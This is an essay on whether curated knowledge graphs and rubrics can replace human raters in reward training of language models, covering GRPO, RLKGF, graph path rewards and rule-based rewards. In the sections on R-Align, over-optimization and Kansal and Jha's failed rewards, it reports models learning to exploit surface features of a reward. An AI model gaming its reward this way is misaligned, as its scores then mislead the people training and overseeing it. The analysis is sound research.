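# Can Curated Knowledge Bases Replace Human Evaluators in Training Language Models?

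## What scores a model's answers, and what human raters are said to add

A language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time by estimating which fragment is most likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large body of general text, then train it further to answer questions or work in a particular field, such as medicine or molecular biology. Much of this later training uses rewards. Something scores the model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. In early systems, the scores came directly or indirectly from people. In specialised fields, those people have to be physicians or biologists, who are slow and expensive. Several research groups have therefore tried to compute the scores from material that experts have already compiled, such as medical terminologies, databases of gene function and written clinical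 rules. Whether such material can replace human evaluators depends a good deal on what we think their job is.

### How training on a reward works

The simplest way to adapt a model is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. Developers give the model questions with finished answers and train it to reproduce those answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with reward training, which teaches the model what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid, without giving it a specific response to copy.

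Reward training runs in a loop. The model receives a question and writes one or more answers, and a reward source, which can be anything that produces a score, gives each answer a number. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the changed model writes new answers. Nobody has to write the right answer in advance, but the reward source must be able to score answers that did not exist when its makers built it. Most implementations also keep the model near its starting point by maximizing the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

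Two algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward, strengthens answers that beat the prediction, and cuts off any update that would shift a fragment's probability too far at once. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the second network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's score, r, with the others:

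advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question. This often happens when the reward source contains nothing on the topic.

### Knowledge graphs and ontologies

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each linking two entities by a named relation. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology in use in more than eighty countries, offers ready examples. The description of viral pneumonia in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics* amounts to three triples:

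- viral pneumonia – is a – pneumonia
- viral pneumonia – causative agent – virus
- viral pneumonia – finding site – structure of parenchyma of lung (the lung's working tissue)

Pneumonia is in turn an infectious disease of the lung, so a program can follow these links and conclude that viral pneumonia is one too.

An ontology is a formal account of a field's concepts, their hierarchy and the relations allowed between them. SNOMED CT is also one. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Concept Model* specifies which concepts may have a relation such as "finding site" and which values that relation may take. It also arranges relations in a hierarchy, so that "causative agent" and "due to" are narrower forms of "associated with". A concept can have several parents, a structure that SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model* calls a polyhierarchy. A scoring program could use the constraints on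 relations, which a bare list of facts lacks, to reject "the finding site of viral pneumonia is a virus" as malformed, even though no curator ever recorded that the statement is false.

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which gathers many such vocabularies and links the different names they use for the same concept. According to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), it holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies, including SNOMED CT. A scoring program needs these links because it has to treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same concept before it can check claims about either.

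Biology's best-known counterpart is the Gene Ontology. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes its terms as covering three aspects of what a gene's product does: its molecular function, the part of the cell where it acts, and the biological process it serves. An annotation links a particular gene product to a term and states the evidence for the link. Over the three years before July 2025, the curators added 768 terms and removed 4,173, largely to simplify the structure and reduce redundancy. A later release notice, Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026), reports 38,263 terms and 14.7 million annotations as of June 2026.

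### The sources of reward

A human rater is a person, expert or not, who scores or ranks a model's answers. Lambert says a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. Because training requires so many scores, developers seldom have people score every answer.

The usual way round this is a learned reward model. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer. In the standard formulation, known as Bradley–Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

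P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The reward model can then score any new answer, but its score only predicts how raters would judge the answer and may be wrong.

With AI feedback, a language model supplies the preference labels or scores instead of a person. Anthropic introduced the approach with Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to pick the better of two answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) mentions two such biases in AI judges, a preference for their own answers and a sensitivity to the order in which answers appear.

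A rule-based reward scores an answer against explicit written conditions, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Rubrics extend this to questions with no single checkable answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one question. Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that asks for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for what the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. A language model usually checks the answer against the criteria, so rubric scoring still involves a good deal of judgment, both in choosing the criteria and in deciding whether an answer meets them.

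A graph reward is a score computed from a knowledge graph or ontology without a person judging the answer. A program might extract the relations stated in an answer and look for matching triples in the graph, or measure how closely the graph connects the answer's entities to those in the question. RLKGF (reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback) uses a graph reward. The score still depends on the curators who judged the facts, perhaps years earlier, but they never saw the answer.

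Finally, an experiment can supply the reward. A model proposes a protein sequence, a laboratory makes the protein, and the score is how tightly it binds to its target. This requires no record of the right answer, but it needs a laboratory and covers only what somebody can measure.

### What human raters are said to add

Advocates of human evaluation say raters have three abilities that a store of facts seems to lack, and some argue that the judgment raters use cannot be written down at all. A clinical case illustrates each ability.

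People who favor human raters most readily cite their sensitivity to context. Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, and a medical knowledge graph may correctly contain the triple "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". But metformin is unsafe for a patient with severe kidney failure, so if the question describes such a patient, a physician will mark the answer "start metformin" wrong.

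Raters also weigh tradeoffs. For example, an 84-year-old woman might have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and have had a bleeding stomach ulcer last year. An anticoagulant would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of another bleed. Medical textbooks contain both facts, and the rater judges how much each risk should count for this patient, who may fear a stroke far more than a bleed.

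The remaining ability is recognising a correct answer that is missing from the knowledge base. A knowledge base last revised in 2018 might list empagliflozin only as a diabetes drug. Later trials showed that it also helps people with heart failure. A cardiologist would accept an answer that names it as a treatment for heart failure, but a lookup would find no matching triple.

These cases describe what a good rater does when alert. They don't settle how far a graph or a rubric can match such a rater, which has to be tested. A tired rater can overlook the kidney failure, which is part of what "noisy" means, and a well-made graph can include the warning about metformin and kidney disease.

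### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the reward source accepts, such as metformin for the patient with kidney failure. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, such as empagliflozin for heart failure. The anticoagulant case is hard to classify as either, because two competent physicians may disagree about it, leaving no agreed answer against which to count errors.

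False negatives depend heavily on coverage, the share of the relevant true facts that a knowledge base contains. Coverage is partial even in a heavily studied area like human genetics. Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology's reviewed annotations cover 84% of human protein-coding genes, and that only 47% have annotations in all three aspects. For bacteria, the average share of genes with any reviewed annotation is 49%. A missing annotation means that no curator has recorded the function, which isn't evidence that the gene lacks it. A reward source that treats missing facts as false will mark a model's correct answer wrong whenever the knowledge base lacks the relevant fact.

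Under GRPO, a gap in the knowledge base can train a model against a sound answer. For example, a model might give four answers when asked which drug to add for a patient with heart failure whose heart pumps weakly. Three name spironolactone, which the 2018 knowledge base lists, and the fourth names empagliflozin, which it omits. All four may be medically sound, but they score 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each spironolactone answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the empagliflozin answer gets −1.73, so the strongest push in the update is against the empagliflozin answer. False positives cause the opposite problem, because once the model has produced a wrong answer that scores well, training makes that answer more common.

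### Three meanings of "stand in for"

A claim that a reward source can replace human raters may mean that the source ranks a fixed set of answers as raters do (*agreement*), that training on it produces a model as good as one trained on raters' scores (*training value*), or that its scores stay accurate while a model is trained to raise them (*durability*).

Agreement is the easiest to measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as its agreement with the true reward on how to order pairs of answers. It also notes that accuracy measured on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those of the model being trained, which are the only answers the reward model scores during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), itself a benchmark, similarly finds that high accuracy is necessary for strong training results but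 not sufficient. Its scores better predict how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers than how well it works in PPO training.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that two language models with almost the same accuracy as graders on three benchmarks had very different effects when used for training. One was RRM-32B, a specialised grader, and the other was the general-purpose Qwen3-14B. Both compare a pair of answers in writing before giving a verdict. The researchers used each grader to train the same smaller model under the same set-up, and the reward climbed steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the grader, the trained model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following. With RRM-32B, its average score on those tests collapsed.

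The explanation that Lai and colleagues propose is that a grader can be right for the wrong reason. In their illustration, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The grader correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but on the ground that it uses bullet points. A model trained on verdicts like that may learn to write bullet points. They measured how often a correct verdict rested on unsound reasoning:

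| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Correct but unsound, RRM-32B | Correct but unsound, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The figures for unsound reasoning depend on another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference reasoning and decided whether the graders' reasoning matched it. Gemini-3-Pro also scored best when it took the test itself. The researchers checked its decisions against human annotators. Lai and colleagues also applied the explanation by training their own graders. When they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter grader only for correct verdicts, 46.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 rested on unsound reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to match the reference, the figure was 29.2%,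 with almost the same accuracy. Language models trained using graders given the stricter reward then made consistent gains over the standard baselines in science, coding, instruction-following and general tasks, as one would expect if the explanation is right.

A score can also be useful for training even if it doesn't stay reliable. In over-optimization, Lambert writes, real quality usually improves along with the reward for a while, then declines as the reward keeps rising. In a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues that Lambert reproduces, the researchers split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to raise one reward model's score and tracked the other's. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first score no longer carried over to the second. Had the researchers stopped a little earlier, they would have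 had a better model, even though the score they used was about to become unreliable.

A reward source can also be useful without agreeing closely with raters. A program that checks the final number in a mathematics answer gives the same score to a clear solution and a muddled one, though almost any rater would prefer the clear one. Yet Lambert reports that training on such checks improves performance in domains where answers are verifiable, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 made the method popular. A graph reward that doesn't measure tone or clarity might likewise disagree with physicians about many pairs of answers and still train a model that gets more of its facts right.

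## The case for using a knowledge graph as the evaluator

A physician who grades a model's diagnosis compares it with known facts about diseases, symptoms and drugs. Advocates of graph rewards argue that if a knowledge graph already contains those facts, a program can make the comparison by itself for every answer the model writes during training.

### The argument

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this argument for medicine in *RLKGF*. They object that human labels are expensive and that raters apply inconsistent standards and subjective preferences. A language model that judges medical answers has gaps in its knowledge and sometimes hallucinates, stating falsehoods as fact. Yan and colleagues expect a graph to avoid the problems of both human raters and language models, because its scores come from recorded expert knowledge and need no preference labels. They assume that people judge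 a response largely by whether it is relevant to the question and whether sound reasoning connects the two. They see counterparts to both criteria in a graph, where related entities have similar neighbours and chains of links connect a symptom to a disease.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, also object that the raters who supply preference labels usually compare finished answers. A learned reward model can therefore mistake fluency or a deferential tone for quality, and a model can earn a high score for a right answer with bad reasoning behind it. Process supervision, in which experts mark each step of the reasoning, is one remedy. It has shown promise in mathematics, but doing the same for medicine would take a vast amount of expert time. With a knowledge graph, a program can check the steps against a path through the graph instead. Dedhia, Kansal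 and Jha (2025) had already proposed this in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, treating each triple as a small verifier that gives a reward when the model recalls or uses the fact correctly.

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group, argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have rigorous formal abstractions. They conclude that other fields should first build explicit abstractions, such as knowledge graphs and ontologies, and then use them to train small specialist models. On this view, a graph supplies the training questions as well as being a cheap substitute for a rater, which affects how we should read the group's results.

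The argument is plausible insofar as grading an answer means checking it against settled facts. Even then, how well a program does this depends on how it turns a graph into a score.

### How RLKGF scores a diagnosis

In RLKGF's task, a patient lists symptoms and the model names one disease from a fixed list. The graph has one kind of relation, "disease – causes – symptom", and includes every disease and symptom in the dataset.

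The program first extracts a subgraph for the patient. It finds the patient's symptoms in the graph, adds every disease linked to at least one of them, and then adds the other symptoms those diseases can cause.

Next it scores each disease with a random walk with restart. Tong, Faloutsos and Pan (2006), in *Fast Random Walk with Restart and Its Applications*, describe this method as a good measure of how relevant one node in a graph is to another. An imaginary walker starts at one of the patient's symptoms and follows links at random. At each step it moves on along a link with probability c, or jumps back to its starting symptom with probability 1 − c. In the long run it spends a stable share of its time at each node, and its share at a disease measures how strongly the graph ties that disease to the symptom. The rule for updating the shares is:

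new shares = c × (shares carried along the links) + (1 − c) × (everything at the starting symptom)

The program repeats the walk from each of the patient's symptoms and converts the results into a path score for each disease, Rp.

A separate semantic score, Rs, measures how similar each disease is in meaning to the patient's symptoms. A graph convolutional network, a neural network that works on graphs, gives every disease and symptom a list of numbers. Each of its two layers blends a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so a disease's final list reflects everything within two links of it. To calculate Rs, the program compares each disease's list with the symptoms' lists using cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction.

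The final reward for naming a disease is a weighted average:

R = µRs + (1 − µ)Rp

Yan and colleagues say the system could learn µ, but they got better results by fixing it at a small value, so the random walk supplies most of the reward. PPO then trains the model to name high-scoring diseases more often, while the rest of the response has little effect on the reward. Yan and colleagues list the limited attention to fluency as a limitation of the method.

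### A random walk worked by hand

Suppose a graph records that pneumonia causes cough and fever, and that rhinitis (an inflamed nose) causes only cough. A patient has both symptoms. RLKGF uses c = 0.7, so the walker returns to its start on 30% of steps.

From cough, the walker can go to either disease, with equal chances. From fever it can only go to pneumonia. From pneumonia it goes to cough or fever with equal chances, and from rhinitis it can only go back to cough. If the walk starts at cough, the long-run shares must satisfy four equations:

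- cough = 0.3 + 0.7 × (½ pneumonia + rhinitis)
- fever = 0.7 × ½ pneumonia
- pneumonia = 0.7 × (½ cough + fever)
- rhinitis = 0.7 × ½ cough

The last equation makes rhinitis 0.35 times cough. Substituting the fever equation into the pneumonia equation gives pneumonia = 0.35 cough + 0.245 pneumonia, so pneumonia is about 0.464 times cough. Substituting both results into the first equation gives cough = 0.506, which then gives the other values. For the walk from fever, the 0.3 moves from the cough equation to the fever equation.

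| Walk starts at | Cough | Fever | Pneumonia | Rhinitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 0.506 | 0.082 | 0.235 | 0.177 |
| Fever | 0.164 | 0.424 | 0.354 | 0.057 |

Averaged over the two symptoms, pneumonia gets 0.294 and rhinitis 0.117, so the diagnosis that explains both symptoms correctly ranks higher. RLKGF then applies a softmax, a function that turns these figures into positive scores that add up to one. A setting called the temperature controls how far apart the scores are. At a temperature of 1, pneumonia would score 0.54 and rhinitis 0.46, which barely separates a good answer from a poor one. At 0.1, the scores would be 0.85 and 0.15.

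In the table, pneumonia also scores higher than rhinitis in the walk from cough alone, even though both diseases explain cough equally well. A walker that reaches fever can return only through pneumonia, which adds to pneumonia's share. The subgraph includes a disease's other symptoms whether or not the patient has them. Pneumonia would therefore score higher even for a patient with a cough and no fever, although a physician would count the missing fever against it.

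Yan and colleagues call c the "restart probability" in their list of settings and in a chart, but in their equation the chance of returning to the start is 1 − c. Their finding that a larger c makes the graph more accurate therefore means that the walker should return less often and explore more of the graph.

### What RLKGF achieved

Yan and colleagues tested the method on four sets of Chinese medical cases. Three are public: MZ (4 diseases, 710 dialogues), DXY (5 diseases, 526 dialogues) and GMD (12 diseases, 2,390 dialogues). They built the fourth, MED-D, from unpublished hospital records, so that no model could have seen the cases in its earlier training. It has 20 diseases, 3,992 dialogues and over 17 symptoms per case, compared with about five per case in the others. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model names the disease the doctor diagnosed.

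They trained seven small language models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, once with RLKGF and once with AI feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for the AI feedback. RLKGF came out ahead for every model on every dataset. The reported average gains over AI feedback are 5.67 points on GMD, 10.73 on DXY, 8.38 on MZ and 1.21 on MED-D. (The individual MED-D scores in fact average to a gain of 2.12 points, so the published 1.21 looks like a slip.)

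A few extreme cases inflate these averages. On DXY, AI feedback made one model, Qwen1.5-4B, worse than before training, and RLKGF beat AI feedback by 37.5 points. Without that model, the average gain on DXY is 6.3 points. The failure also depended heavily on the choice of judge. When Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the same model's accuracy on DXY after AI feedback rose from 31.4% to 62.5%, compared with 68.9% for RLKGF. On GMD, AI feedback from the larger judge slightly beat RLKGF for this model.

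The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-3B, which was the most accurate of the seven models on three of the four datasets before training. The last column gives the accuracy of a program that picks the disease with the highest graph score, without using a language model.

| Dataset | Before training | AI feedback | RLKGF | Supervised fine-tuning | Graph alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMD | 63.6% | 67.2% | 71.1% | 75.5% | 79.1% |
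| DXY | 45.3% | 65.4% | 73.1% | 49.5% | 82.5% |
| MZ | 37.9% | 54.7% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 68.5% |
| MED-D | 35.5% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 48.2% | 80.5% |

The graph agrees with doctors far more often than the models trained on it do, but its training value on MED-D was low. Its top choice there was right in four cases out of five, yet training on its scores raised the model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that longer questions are harder for a small model to learn from, and that the gaps between the graph's scores shrink as the number of possible diseases grows. Small gaps would matter because, as the softmax example shows, the model gains little by naming the right disease if it scores only slightly above the other diseases.

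The last column also helps explain the win over AI feedback. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, diagnosed only 42.6% of the DXY cases correctly by itself, compared with 82.5% for the graph. The graph contained the relevant links between diseases and symptoms, while the judge had only what it had learned in training. When Yan and colleagues put the patient's subgraph in GPT-4o-mini's prompt, its accuracy on DXY rose to 75.6%, and it improved on the other three datasets too. They did not train a model on the preferences of a judge that was given the graph. That comparison would have shown whether it is better to compute a reward from a graph or to give the graph to a language model that acts as the judge.

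Yan and colleagues judged that supervised fine-tuning remained the most effective way to teach the models medical knowledge, but the results varied with the amount of data. On the two larger datasets, GMD and MED-D, full fine-tuning beat RLKGF for all seven models. On the two smaller ones, RLKGF won 9 of 14 comparisons. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on GMD and tested it on DXY. The RLKGF version scored 61.2%, while the fine-tuned version scored 36.8%, below the untrained model's 45.3%. This test covered only one model and one pair of datasets, but it suggests that a graph reward may be most useful when labelled cases are scarce or come from a different source.

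Yan and colleagues call RLKGF a competitive alternative to human feedback, but they never trained a model on human feedback for comparison. They support the claim indirectly, citing an earlier report that human and AI feedback typically reach about 70% of the performance of supervised fine-tuning and saying that RLKGF consistently meets this standard. On MED-D, five of the seven models fall below it. The study gives good evidence that a graph built around a dataset's own diseases is a better source of reward than a small language model working from memory, but it doesn't show how either compares with physicians. The method also did worse with a less complete graph, and the trained model misdiagnosed a published case in which many diseases fitted the symptoms.

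### Rewarding a path through the graph

RLKGF scores the disease a model names. Kansal and Jha also score the reasoning that leads to an answer, which requires questions paired in advance with a chain of facts. They get these questions from a pipeline that Dedhia and colleagues built on a medical graph derived from UMLS.

The pipeline picks a starting entity, favoring those it has used least, and follows links at random for a set number of steps, or hops. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, then turns the path into a multiple-choice question about a patient, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes reasoning that follows the path to the answer. Two language models, including the one that wrote the question, check the result, and the pipeline keeps the question only if both approve.

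In one published example, the path runs from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a rare lung disease, to pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung's arteries), and then to nitric oxide, which treats the hypertension. The question describes a 35-year-old man with signs of both conditions and asks for the most appropriate therapy. The correct option is sildenafil, which isn't on the path. Curators supplied the facts in the path, but a language model invented the patient, the wrong options and, in this case, the right answer. The method therefore still depends on the judgment of a fallible language model, which advocates of graph rewards want to avoid, when the questions are written, though not when the answers are scored.

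Kansal and Jha generated 24,660 training questions from paths of one to three hops. They used 19,660 for supervised fine-tuning and the other 5,000 for GRPO with a reward of two parts, R = Rbin + Rpath. The answer part, Rbin, is +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The path part depends on how many of the path's entities the model mentions in its reasoning:

coverage = path entities mentioned / all entities on the path

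Rpath = the smaller of 1.5 and (1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if the model mentions at least two path entities)

Another factor reduces Rpath when the text repeats itself. The program matches words that represent the entities but doesn't check whether the model connects the entities correctly, so a false statement about an entity on the path earns as much as a true one.

One of Kansal and Jha's sample answers illustrates the problem. The patient is a 17-year-old girl with bone cancer who may need an anabolic steroid, and the right answer concerns the risk of birth defects. The trained model picks that answer but claims in its reasoning that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age". The reward formula would deduct nothing for this error, but it would give less than full marks because the path also passes through hydroxycarbamide, a drug that a sound argument need not mention.

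The earlier formula can give a model credit for naming concepts on the way to a wrong answer. To prevent this, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026) gives wrong answers no credit for their paths. It also scores answers +1 or −1, lowers the weight on coverage to 0.8 and caps the path part of the score at 0.8. The table applies both formulas to three invented answers to a three-hop question, whose path has four entities, and leaves out the penalties for length and repetition.

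| Final answer | Path entities mentioned | Kansal and Jha's reward | Stephen and Jha's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 of 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Right | 1 of 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 4 of 4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Under the original formula, a wrong answer that names every entity on the path scores 0.1 higher than a right answer that names only one. This small margin matters because Kansal and Jha had the model write just two answers per question, and the GRPO formula then gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are. If these two answers came up together, training would push the model toward the wrong one as strongly as it ever pushes it toward a right one. The case is extreme, since a model that names every entity on the path will often get the answer right, but it shows why the later formula is safer.

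### Results and failed rewards

Kansal and Jha tested the model on ICD-Bench, 3,675 questions that Dedhia and colleagues made with the same pipeline from paths of two to five hops. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with fine-tuning and the graph reward answered 83.62% correctly. The same model scored 75.95% when fine-tuned on all 24,660 training questions without reward training. The reward-trained model led by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although neither model had trained on paths longer than three hops. On the hardest fifth of their difficulty scale, the reward raised accuracy from 48.93% to 56.75%.

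Kansal and Jha take the widening gap as evidence that the reward teaches a model to combine facts. The gap is large enough to take seriously, since 11.1 points on ICD-Bench's 225 five-hop questions is 25 more correct answers. However, the model's accuracy on five-hop questions was 89.33%, well above its overall average. If the longest chains are easier than the short ones, the number of hops can't be a very good measure of how much reasoning a question requires. Dedhia and colleagues had noticed that paths beyond three hops often run through weak or meaningless relations, and kept only the small share that made sense. A model may be able to answer some of these questions without following the whole path.

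The comparison between the two 14-billion-parameter models doesn't show how much of the gain came from the path, because reward training on the answer key alone might have achieved most of it. Kansal and Jha tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model, where they also tried other rewards. One measured how many words the model's reasoning shared with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another scored "thinking quality" by length, numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore".

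| Reward after fine-tuning (8-billion-parameter model) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 70.86% |
| Answer key only, scored 1 or 0 | 79.46% |
| Answer key only, scored +0.1 or −1 | 79.54% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Path and answer key, scored 1 or 0 | 68.03% |
| Path and answer key, scored +0.1 or −1 | 82.20% |
| Path, answer key (1 or 0), similarity and thinking quality | 55.21% |

Rewarding similarity led the model to imitate the style of the reference reasoning, and rewarding "thinking quality" led it to produce useless chains of reasoning with the right surface features. Combining all the rewards left the model far worse than fine-tuning alone. Reward training without fine-tuning first didn't work well either. None of those runs reached 70.86%, and at every amount of training data, adding the path to the answer key made the result worse.

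The path seems to carry useful information, since rewarding the model for following it, without checking its answers, improved its score by more than eight points. But rewarding correct answers alone worked just as well, and adding the path reward brought only another 2.7 points. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning therefore didn't require a reward for the reasoning, though it still depended on the graph indirectly, because the questions and answer key came from graph paths.

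Even the 2.7-point gain is uncertain. Under GRPO only the differences between scores matter, so scoring answers +0.1 or −1 is almost the same as scoring them 1 or 0, because the gap between right and wrong is 1.1 or 1. When the answer key was the only reward, the two versions gave nearly identical results. But when Kansal and Jha added the path, one version reached 82.20% and the other 68.03%. They attribute this to instability when the path is combined with a reward that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Little in the published formula explains such a difference, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run, or that the runs differed in some other way. With only one reported figure for each setting, it is hard to tell whether a 2.7-point gain would hold if the experiment were repeated.

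### When the reward and the test come from the same graph

Kansal and Jha drew the training questions, the path reward and the test from one graph, and they say they did so to keep training and evaluation consistent. This limits what the test can show, but memorized paths don't explain the results. The pipeline removed any training question whose path exactly matched a test path, though individual facts could appear in both sets. Only 1% of test questions shared a chain of three facts with a training question. Accuracy on those was 78.4%, compared with 82.0% on questions that shared no facts with the training set. The model learned to combine this graph's facts in new ways, for questions written in a familiar style.

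The test can't show whether the facts are true, current or sufficient for treating patients. If the graph links a drug to a disease it doesn't treat, the fine-tuning data teaches the model that link, the reward reinforces its use, and the test marks the resulting answer correct. Higher accuracy on ICD-Bench would then partly measure how well the model had learned the graph's mistakes. A physician writing questions independently might expose the error, but the pipeline doesn't require a physician to see the questions at any stage.

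Outside exams give some idea of how far the gains from graph-based training extend. Dedhia and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, on 24,000 graph-derived questions, without a reward. On ICD-Bench it beat other openly available models, including the original QwQ-32B, by 10 to 20 points. Results on four established medical tests were mixed. Its score fell from 85.6% to 82.7% on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and rose by five points on PubMedQA, 1.8 on MedMCQA and 0.2 on a medical subset of MMLU. Dedhia and colleagues argue that such exams mostly test recall rather than the ability to combine facts. That may be so, but the large gains appeared only on ICD-Bench, which has the same origin as the training questions. Kansal and Jha reported no outside exam results for their reward-trained model.

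Stephen and Jha repeated the approach in neuroscience with a graph drawn from a single textbook. They used one language model to extract the triples and kept only those that two others both rated accurate. Fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.1% to 87.3% on questions of three to five hops, and training with the revised reward raised it to 89.5%. The revised reward added 3.2 points at five hops and about 2 at three and four. The test questions again came from the same graph. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that nobody has tested the model on open-ended questions or on knowledge outside the book, and that it doesn't cover recent discoveries missing from the textbook.

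Two other medical projects used tests that didn't come from the graph behind the reward. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for reproducing the entities, relations and connected reasoning in a small evidence graph made for each training case. The reward also checked the final answer. On three outside tests, the model scored 1.5 to 2.7 points higher than a version trained only by fine-tuning. This suggests that rewarding graph-like reasoning can modestly improve results on questions beyond those used in training. But language models built the evidence graphs from reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gain is weak evidence about the value of expert-curated knowledge.

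*Lung-R1* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to clinical practice. It used a graph of lung disease with 164,308 links, built by a language model that extracted facts from guidelines and other sources, with clinicians controlling the quality. The reward combines three scores: how well the diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis for the case, what share of the medical claims in the reasoning the graph supports, and whether the steps use valid relations in the right direction. For the second score, a fully supported claim counts as 1 and a partly supported one as 0.5, so an answer with eight claims, five fully supported and two partly supported, gets 6/8, or 0.75. Unlike Kansal and Jha's coverage, this score penalizes unsupported claims, including true ones that the graph lacks.

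Zeng and colleagues tested the model on 300 real patient records held out from training. It scored 4.36 out of 5 for diagnosis, against 4.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the other systems they compared. The model had also trained on 3,569 other patient records with their diagnoses, and the reward used reference diagnoses. The study therefore supports using a graph alongside clinicians' judgments of real cases, but it doesn't show that a graph can replace them.

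## The case for written rules and rubrics

When a parent asks for antibiotics, a doctor would expect the reply, for example, to say that they won't help against a virus, ask how long the fever has lasted and explain when to go to hospital. A knowledge graph can record that antibiotics act on bacteria, but it has no triple for these expectations. Advocates of written criteria think that experts can put them into words, and that a program or language model can then apply them to any number of answers. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) make this argument for clinical notes in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. Expert review is too slow to repeat every time a system changes, so they have clinicians record their judgment once, as criteria for each case.

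### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

An early version of this approach taught a chatbot which requests to refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that when human raters ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Constitutional AI replaces the raters with a model, but a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. The OpenAI researchers instead wrote a detailed policy and broke it into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply. One proposition is that the reply contains a short apology, and another is that it criticizes the user's request in judgmental language.

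In their experience, language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes a similar finding from another study, in which yes-or-no checklists raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45.

To score a reply, a grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then say which combinations are ideal, flawed or unacceptable for the type of request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief, polite refusal, while a harmless question about crime calls for help. The probabilities of the propositions and of these classes give each reply 18 to 23 numbers, φ, and the reward adds them, with weights w, to the score from a learned reward model:

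total reward = learned reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The learned reward model came from human comparisons that considered only helpfulness. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, with a known order of quality, and penalized any pair in which the better reply didn't lead by at least 1:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1 + total for the worse reply − total for the better reply)

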